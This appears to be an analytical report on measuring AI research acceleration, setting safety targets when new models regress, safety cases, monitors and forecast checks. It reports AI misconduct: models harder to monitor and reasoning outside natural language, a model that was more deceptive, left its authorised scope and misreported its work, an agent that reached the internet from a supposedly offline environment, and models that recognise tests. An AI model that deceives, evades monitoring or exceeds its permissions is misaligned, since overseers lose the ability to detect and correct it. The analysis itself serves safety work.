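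The choice of breakpoint can also hide a change. Suppose there is no jump, but the pace doubles in April. A breakpoint in April gives a ratio of 2, but one in the previous October gives 1.35, because the fit averages the faster months with the slower ones. A company could fall on either side of the threshold by moving the breakpoint six months. It would be safer to set the rule for choosing the breakpoint before the next scores come in, and to publish the ratio for each reasonable date.

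The measured pace also depends on which models are included. Thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be described as showing a step up at Mythos with no other change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule that out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express, there were three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and they finished training between July and October.

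This threshold should use internal models, since those are the ones that help Anthropic's researchers, but all the models have to be dated the same way. If a chart places older models at their release dates and the newest ones two months before release, the last year contains 14 months of progress, and a steady trend gives a ratio of 1.17. METR's data included only one unreleased model from 2022, which is too little to establish how long the older models were available internally before release.

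### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The best objection comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist. When the industry's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, most of the speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. So the later change may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching Anthropic later than OpenAI.

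This explanation fits the timing and is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. It explains October 2026 less well, for which METR relied on interviews and data that nostalgebraist couldn't see. If the cause is a delayed training method, the slope should bend once and then hold steady, as it did at OpenAI. If AI research assistance is driving progress, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other companies with good assistants should speed up again. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, which favours AI research assistance as the explanation, but judging by the lag calculation, it will probably take several more models to be sure.

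An industry's total can also accelerate when no single company does, if a faster-growing company is catching up with the others. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he counts grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. A regulator applying a rate threshold to the whole industry would need to check each company's rate separately.

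Increased spending is another possible explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out training compute specifically, because a company can also spend more on staff or on chips for experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

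Staff reports are little help in working out how much of the progress is due to AI. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a research project consists of waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. The project then takes 54% of the original time, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

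The term "AI-caused doubling" still needs a definition. At METR's central figures, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the increase, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18. Adding AI's contribution to the old pace gives 1.72, while the actual pace is 1.6 times the pace without AI. The table gives three possible definitions, the slope ratio each requires if AI's share stays at 80%, and a rough chance that the true ratio is at least that high. The chances come from treating METR's confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

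| Definition of the threshold | Slope ratio required | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has doubled, mainly because of AI | 2 | 40% |
| AI has added as much as the whole of the old pace | 2.25 | 20% |
| The pace is twice what it would be without AI | 2.67 | 4% |

The chance varies tenfold depending on the definition, even though the data are the same. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who takes Anthropic's policy and METR's findings together to show that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her reading is reasonable under the first definition but hard to defend under the last.

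However, a developer doesn't need to be sure before acting. In the earlier example comparing early and late safeguards, a 10% chance was enough to justify starting. The first two definitions meet that standard, and the third may too with the higher cost ratio that suits catastrophic harm.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

AECI consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to such "well-specified tasks" and might not extend to messier work. A company that trains hard on gradable tasks could double its pace on the index without improving any faster at choosing good research questions.

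On real tasks inside the companies, Naam puts the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time at about nine minutes for Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates based on capability indices are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A constant gap wouldn't affect a slope ratio, because it would lower the whole line by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, which would make the index's slope misleading. He has little data from Anthropic, though, so he can't say what its ratio would be on real work.

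The error could also be in the opposite direction. METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Anthropic could test both possibilities by having people grade its models on a fixed sample of past research tasks and calculating the same slope ratio from those grades.

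A slope ratio also depends on the scale, like any comparison of distances. A company can reduce this problem by publishing a timetable of predicted scores. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic could have listed the scores that its old trend predicted for October 2026 and October 2027. A model that reached the second score by the first date would have made two years of predicted progress in one year, and this would remain true under any change of scale that kept the scores in order. The company still has to choose a scale to draw up the timetable, but it does so before it knows the results.

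### May a forecast count as a crossing?

On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic said in the securities filing described earlier that it had already met its threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Later that month, Naam still described Anthropic as saying it would reach the threshold soon. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on whether a forecast counts as meeting the threshold.

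There is a good case for counting a forecast of faster progress toward the threshold. A measured slope describes past progress, and on the illustrative figures, even a doubling of the pace takes four to six months to detect. METR also calls this an early warning threshold, and a warning loses much of its value if it is issued only after the acceleration is proven. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default.

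But forecasts of this quantity have been poor. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders also can't check a company's expectations about models that nobody else has seen. And if a company can declare a threshold crossed based on a forecast, it may also want to use a forecast to declare itself back below the threshold when the safeguards become inconvenient.

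Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the filing, and a company in that position has reason to disclose a risk early in case investors later accuse it of hiding one. Declaring the threshold met also commits Anthropic to little, because its current policy requires a delay only in the two situations set out earlier. A forecast that triggered a burdensome duty would be stronger evidence of what the company believes.

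McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Outsiders could test the forecast if that analysis included the AECI scores Anthropic expects from its next models, with dates, and what it would conclude if they fell short. In the illustrative case, the old pace is 2.5 points per release and the doubled pace is 5. If Anthropic predicted 15 points over three releases and its models gained 7 or 8, it would have to explain the shortfall or withdraw the claim.

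## Setting safety targets when safety can get worse

Faster progress leaves developers less time to prepare safeguards for the next model, and safeguards that worked on the last model may work less well on the new one. Safety targets therefore have to account for regressions, in which a new model does worse than its predecessor on some measure of safety.

### Better on some measures, worse on others

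When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Fortune (2026) described a possible cause, a more efficient architecture in which the model does part of its reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first press report on this had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the method. A change in architecture could lower monitorability abruptly, whatever the earlier trend.

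On most other measures, OpenAI found Astra safer than Sol. Astra was harder to trick into breaking its rules and less likely to cause data loss or make unauthorised transactions. It handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

The drop in flags is good news, but it is weaker evidence if the monitors depend on the model's written reasoning. Suppose monitors flag 90 of an old model's 100 serious failures, but catch only 60% of a new model's. If the new model gets 45 flags, it had 75 failures and the monitors missed 30 of them, three times as many as before, even though the number of flags halved. A real count of flags has the same ambiguity unless the developer also estimates the share of failures that its monitors catch.

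One outside test was less favourable to Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations, the UK's AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Greater hacking skill may explain part of the difference, because a model can't complete an attack that is too hard for it.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety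 concerns*. But it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain sees a trade-off, presumably because a model that learns to push past obstacles may also push past limits that the user set.

Anthropic's overall risk rating also rose, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A more capable model can do more harm without misbehaving more often, so the higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model behaves worse. Because the ratings are words, outsiders can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

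### Four kinds of target

A fixed floor is a level of safety that every model must meet. A no-regression rule requires each model to be at least as safe as the last one. A scheduled target requires a set improvement every year. A target tied to capability or use becomes stricter as models can do more harm or take on more work.

Suppose a developer's models take a million actions in the starting year, with 40 serious failures, and the number of actions quadruples each year. The table shows what each kind of target would allow three years later, when the models take 64 million actions.

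| Target | Failures allowed per million actions | Expected failures that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor: at most 40 failures per million | 40 | 2,560 |
| No regression, if each model only matches the last | 40 | 2,560 |
| Failure rate halves every year | 5 | 320 |
| Expected failures stay at 40 a year | 0.625 | 40 |

A fixed floor is the easiest target to check, and it assumes nothing about the path of progress. It suits requirements that shouldn't vary between models, such as response times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the concern involves a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, an agent in training reached the internet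 from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitors raised the alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. Averaging the two times could have hidden the fact that only the alert was fast enough for a 30-minute target.

A no-regression rule would catch a decline in safety that stays above the floor, but it is sensitive to noise. A new model that is exactly as safe as the last will still score worse on a noisy test about half the time. On ten independent measures, its chance of scoring at least as well on all ten is about 1 in 1,000. A developer therefore has to allow some tolerance, but small increases in risk can compound. Ten releases that each raise the failure rate by 10% multiply it by 2.6. Comparing every model with a fixed older model as well as with the last one would prevent this gradual decline.

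The rule also has to specify whether it applies to each measure or to an average. A rule applied to each measure would have blocked Astra because Astra's monitorability fell, even though the model behaved better in most other tests. A rule based on an average might have let Astra through without anyone having to justify that fall. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also found that several developers compare their models with rival companies' models, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

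A scheduled improvement is a straight-line path for safety, usually on a logarithmic scale. It gives researchers a goal and a budget. But the yearly rate is a forecast of what safety research can achieve, and after a good year, safety can get worse without missing the target. In the example, the limit falls from 40 failures per million to 20 and then 10. If the first year's model achieved 5, its successor could fail twice as often and still meet the target.

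OpenAI already ties some requirements to capability, on top of the capability thresholds in its framework. Its monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, according to Help Net Security. When OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the rule to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI has since proposed that all companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows.

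### The effect of growing use

The last row of the table is so much stricter than the others because total harm depends on how much work the models do:

expected harm = actions × failures per action × average harm per failure

If failures per action halve each year while actions grow fourfold, expected failures double each year (4 × ½ = 2). After three years there are eight times as many, although the failure rate has fallen by almost 90%. To hold the number of failures constant, the developer has to cut the rate to a quarter of its previous level every year. If the average failure also does twice as much harm each year, perhaps because customers give the models access to more important systems, the developer has to cut the rate to an eighth each year to hold total harm constant.

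The failure rate per action can also be misleading about the failure rate per task. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem for a long time, and observed failures that its existing tests hadn't captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure, the chance is 0.1% for a task of 100 actions and 9.5% for a task of 10,000. A developer whose models moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would see failures per task rise almost a hundredfold, even if each action were as safe as before.

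It may be acceptable for some kinds of harm to increase in total as use grows. Four times as much use presumably brings more benefit, and people accept more car accidents in total when there are more drivers. For ordinary mistakes that a company can correct or pay for, a steady rate per task may be enough. The argument for holding the total constant, or lowering it, is much stronger for irreversible harms, because the benefits of other tasks don't undo a catastrophe.

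### Proving that failures are rare

A target of 0.625 failures per million actions is also very hard to verify. Let p be the true chance of failure and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. After 1,000 clean trials, a developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 474,000 trials to make the same claim.

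A test as large as OpenAI's simulation would fall well short of this. Even with no failures, 54,000 trials would show only that the rate was below 1 in 18,000. A system that did a million such tasks a day could still have about 55 serious failures in that time.

A target that becomes four times as strict each year also needs four times as many trials each year. A developer who starts with 300,000 trials would need 19.2 million after three years. At some point this becomes impractical, and the developer has to rely on other evidence, such as evidence that barriers limit the damage when a model fails.

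The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't, as METR's time-horizon data showed. If a developer runs 3,000 scenarios 100 times each, and each scenario always gives the same result, the 300,000 trials count as only 3,000, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

Models that recognise tests weaken the evidence further, because good behaviour in a recognised test may not carry over to real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 300,000 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30,000 provide information about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the model recognised every trial, a clean record would provide no bound. A bigger test doesn't solve this problem, but more realistic tasks may, if the model can't tell them from its normal work.

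OpenAI suggests that developers treat test recognition as a safety target in itself, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting levels that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible, because recognition affects how far developers can trust their other safety results. The limit should be low. At 50% recognition, a developer loses half of its useful trials. It also has to estimate that rate correctly, because an unnoticed rise to 95% would cut the remaining useful trials by a factor of ten.

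### Limits on risk

A risk threshold is the most risk a developer will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. For example, a developer might require the chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people to be less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Like a fixed floor, it doesn't depend on safety following a particular path from one model to the next. A model that would exceed the limit fails even if it is much safer than the previous one, and a model that scores worse on one test can pass if other safeguards make up for it.

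A single limit on expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, can be misleading. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and the certain death of one person both come to one expected death, yet most people would want different rules for them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping the likelihood of an outcome against its possible levels of severity. A developer could then set a separate probability limit for each level, with much lower limits for the worst ones.

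Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. If experts put the chance of a disaster somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the estimate doesn't show whether the risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer then needs another rule, such as comparing the top of the range with the limit. Raman and colleagues favour erring on the side of safety, and want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon rather than exact ones later.

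A risk limit for one company can also be too loose for the world. If twelve developers each accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, the combined chance over ten years would be about 1.2%, assuming the risks were independent. A regulator could set the total first and divide it among developers, but a company cannot do this alone.

Developers have hardly begun to set such limits. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can't easily examine this implicit limit. An explicit limit also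 makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" would be much easier to judge if each label stood for a range of probabilities.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a way to argue that a system meets such a limit. In 2024, Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Anthropic added that the argument would ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough for either.

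Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that such a case can use: the model lacks dangerous capabilities, safeguards prevent harm even if it has them, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Progress can invalidate any of them. Once OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it could no longer claim that the model lacked the capability and had to depend on safeguards and alignment. Lower monitorability weakens the case for the safeguards. Every model therefore needs its own argument, even if its predecessor had a good one.

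OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

In the procedure described by 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team documents its methods for training the model for alignment, isolating it and monitoring it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. Training also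 pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. This would help stop a regression in one model from spreading to its successors.

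The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A developer using both would still have to make sure that the evidence from training remained valid once the model had more freedom. The reviewers also need a risk limit to judge the case against. Without one, they can judge whether the argument is well made, but they must each decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

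### Do safety scores just follow capability?

Some apparent progress on safety may come from capability alone. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated closely with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety score as an achievement of its safety research.

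That finding concerns models that are now well out of date, but the same problem could affect a scheduled target. If safety scores rise with capability, a developer may meet a target for yearly improvement without doing any safety work. One remedy is to subtract the gain expected from capability. Suppose earlier models gained half a point on a safety test for every ECI point. A new model that is 10 ECI points ahead should then gain 5 points on the test. If it gains 7, only the extra 2 are evidence of progress beyond what capability would predict.

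A more capable model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it understands its instructions better is still safer to use. A correlation between capability and safety also doesn't establish that capability caused the improvement, because developers often improve their safety training while building larger models.

The two OpenAI models suggest that some safety measures don't improve with capability. Astra was much more capable than Sol but less monitorable, and GPT-6.1 Astra improved on persistence but got worse at staying within scope. Two models aren't enough to refute a comparison of dozens, and Ren and colleagues claimed only that many safety benchmarks follow capability. But the examples count against using any single safety score as a target, because a score that follows capability would have kept rising despite both regressions.

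Subtracting the expected change can itself mislead when a measure tends to fall. If monitorability usually drops by 5 points for a given gain in capability and drops by only 3 this time, safety researchers may deserve credit for the difference, but the monitors would still catch fewer failures than before. The adjusted score is useful for judging research, but the target should use the unadjusted level because the harm depends on it.

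### When to accept a dip, and who decides

OpenAI accepted Astra's lower monitorability but rejected GPT-6.1 Astra's weaker respect for limits. For Astra, it cited better overall alignment results and noted that the worrying findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection. It also extended monitoring to all of Astra's external use that involved tools. For the long-running model, it paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Some failures had appeared only in use, so a ban on any decline in safety would have kept OpenAI from learning about them.

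A small release can limit the harm from a temporary drop in safety. Suppose a new model fails three times as often as the old one but does only 10% of the work. Total failures rise by 20% (0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2). If this lasts two months, it adds about 3% to the year's failures. That increase could be worth accepting to learn how to fix a model that makes ordinary mistakes, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

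Monitorability deserves a stricter rule than most measures because when it gets worse, a developer is also less able to notice when anything else does. A developer can usually see and correct other changes, such as a model becoming slower to refuse harmful requests. Better alignment can compensate for worse monitoring for a time, but part of the evidence for better alignment comes from monitoring. A developer that accepts a decline in monitorability should at least have another source of evidence that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it needs to develop methods for gathering such evidence.

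Companies' frameworks often leave unclear who has the authority to accept a dip in safety. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, and don't make clear who has the final say. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group may review a decision about whether protections are sufficient, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee that decision.

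The veto in the September guidelines is a clear improvement, because it lets one worried person stop a run. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of recognising an unsafe run, a single veto would stop it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% under majority vote. But vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe run, vetoes would stop 27% of safe runs, compared with 3% under majority vote. For severe risks, the extra delays are probably worth it. However, the calculation assumes the reviewers judge independently, and three executives of the same company share deadlines and commercial pressures.

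Outside assessors could help with that. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The agreements let the assessors report a problem but not veto a release.

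The people who approve a dip should also set its terms before they see how the model sells. They would need to state how far the measure may fall, how much work the model may do in the meantime, and the date by which the measure must recover. An extension should require approval from someone outside the team that wants the release. If nobody approves one by that date, the developer should go back to the older model.

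## Judging whether progress is on track

An interim check can show planners that they are likely to miss a target while they still have time to act, but it can also understate or overstate progress. A capability may look far off a few weeks before it arrives, or an index may rise on schedule while the work it is supposed to represent hardly improves.

### Drawing the path before the reading

An interim check compares a measurement with an expected path, so someone has to specify that path first. Forecasters often skip this step. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction, but says it would have been better if the company had defined the prediction more precisely and also predicted what would happen before that date.

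Before the first check, a planner should write down:

- the test, including its version, the tools a model may use and any limit on cost
- the scale, and the expected value at each checkpoint
- the band of error around each value
- what counts as ahead or behind, and what happens in either case.

The band has to cover measurement error as well as doubt about the path. For a measure that grows exponentially, a planner can express both in doublings:

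distance from path = (log₂ measured − log₂ expected) / √(s² + m²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the forecast for that date, and m is the standard deviation of the measurement. A distance below 1 is consistent with being on track, and a distance above 2 is good evidence of being ahead or behind. A distance between 1 and 2 is a reason to test again.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) includes a forecast that can be checked this way. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A straight line on a logarithmic scale from five hours to 24 would have put the horizon at 5.9 hours on 20 February. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that day and corrected it to about 12 hours in early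 March. Two days after the correction, Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

The formula supports a milder conclusion. METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours gives an m of about 0.93 doublings. Cotra's range gives an s of 0.84 for the end of the year, or about 0.27 after five weeks if uncertainty grows with the square root of time. The reading was therefore about one standard deviation above the path. Even if her median were right, a reading at least that high would occur about 15% of the time. The May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours against an expected 8.3, strengthened her case, but both estimates came from the same tasks and may share the same errors.

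Checks are most useful when competing forecasts predict very different results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) suggests that very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. Greenblatt concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

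### ARC-AGI-3: behind in July, on target in September

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must discover the rules and goals by playing. ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026. Suppose that on launch day a planner had set a target of 60% by 3 September. The starting point is 0.4%, the official score that OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives for GPT-5.5. The table compares the best official scores with two straight-line paths, one in percentage points and one in log odds (the logit scale described earlier).

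| Date | Line in percentage points | Line in log odds | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 25% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 24 July | 45% | 25% | 30.16% |
| 3 September | 60% | 60% | 62.7% |

The July score, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was about 15 percentage points below the line. If scores had kept rising at the same average daily rate, they would have reached 60% around 22 November. Instead, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% only 41 days after the July score.

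On a log-odds scale, the July reading was slightly ahead of schedule. The planner could have chosen that scale in March, because the score cannot exceed 100%, but the June reading would still have caused a false alarm. The best score rises only when someone releases a better model, so it can be well below any smooth path just before a strong release. One remedy is to lower the bottom of the band by the gain that a single release might bring.

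Cases like this are easy to find afterwards, so this one doesn't show that measures 15 points behind usually catch up. But it is a good reason not to cancel safeguards because of one low reading.

### Leaving most of the gain until the end

If progress can arrive late, planners may be tempted to set targets that stay low for years and then rise steeply. American schools tried this under the No Child Left Behind Act, which required all pupils to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. Section 1111 required states to set interim goals that rose in "equal increments", but it allowed two years before the first increase and up to three years between later ones, so the increases didn't have to be evenly spaced.

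California divided the required gain in English for its younger pupils into eight steps of 10.8 percentage points, with one in 2005, one in 2008 and one each year from 2009 to 2014. Halfway through the twelve years, the goal had risen by only a quarter of the total, so a school could be on track in 2008 and still need to improve three times as fast from then on. The federal government later waived the 2014 deadline for most states, and Congress replaced the law in 2015.

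Judging progress against a straight line can also be unfair. One of the Millennium Development Goals, which grew out of a United Nations declaration in 2000, was to cut deaths among children under five by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. When the goal was adopted, 40% of that period had already passed. A country that had made no progress in the 1990s would have needed to improve 1.7 times as fast as the original line required to meet the goal.

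The economist William Easterly objected in 2009 that the goals were unfair to Africa, partly because a proportional target demands more from countries with high death rates. A country with 180 deaths per 1,000 births had to prevent 120 of them, while a country with 30 had to prevent 20. The choice of scale also affects whether a country appears on track before the deadline. If the first country had reached 100 deaths by 2005, it would have been ahead of a straight line (108) but behind a constant percentage decline (93).

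### A stall at one success rate

The opposite of the ARC-AGI-3 error is to report that progress is on track because a general index is rising, even though the measure closest to the goal has stalled. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argues that this is happening in AI research. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Meanwhile, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had been rising by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the frontier.

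Whether OpenAI's data show a stall depends on which success rate is used. The top two rows below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The bottom two are rough calculations made by fitting a logistic curve, like METR's, through the middle of each range of task lengths.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
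| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2-fold |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks. The 80% horizon barely moved because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made success fall less steeply with task length. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. The October result is close to Naam's figure of 16 minutes, but this is partly luck because he got his figure by adjusting OpenAI's data.

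His adjustments address a difficulty with high success rates. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. An improving agent could stall below that level because too many of its requests are ambiguous or impossible.

That doesn't make 80% the wrong choice. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. An agent that succeeds half the time can be useful to a researcher who checks every result, but not to a company that lets agents work unsupervised. The planner should choose the success rate that the intended use requires before seeing which rate gives the more convenient trend.

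OpenAI adds that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. Success varied from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing software that serves models to users. If staff had split their requests evenly between those two, the average success rate would be 52%. If they later delegated three harder tasks for every easier one, it would fall to 38.5%, even if the agents were still as good at both. A fixed sample of tasks would remove this effect.

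The way success was counted is also open to doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that first made such data public, excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI published new results on 18 November, but Naam notes that the methodology had also changed, so joining the two series is unreliable without checking the overlap.

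Readers have drawn different conclusions from the new evidence. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart as a reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate capability trends. By contrast, thezvi cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Naam had conceded in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

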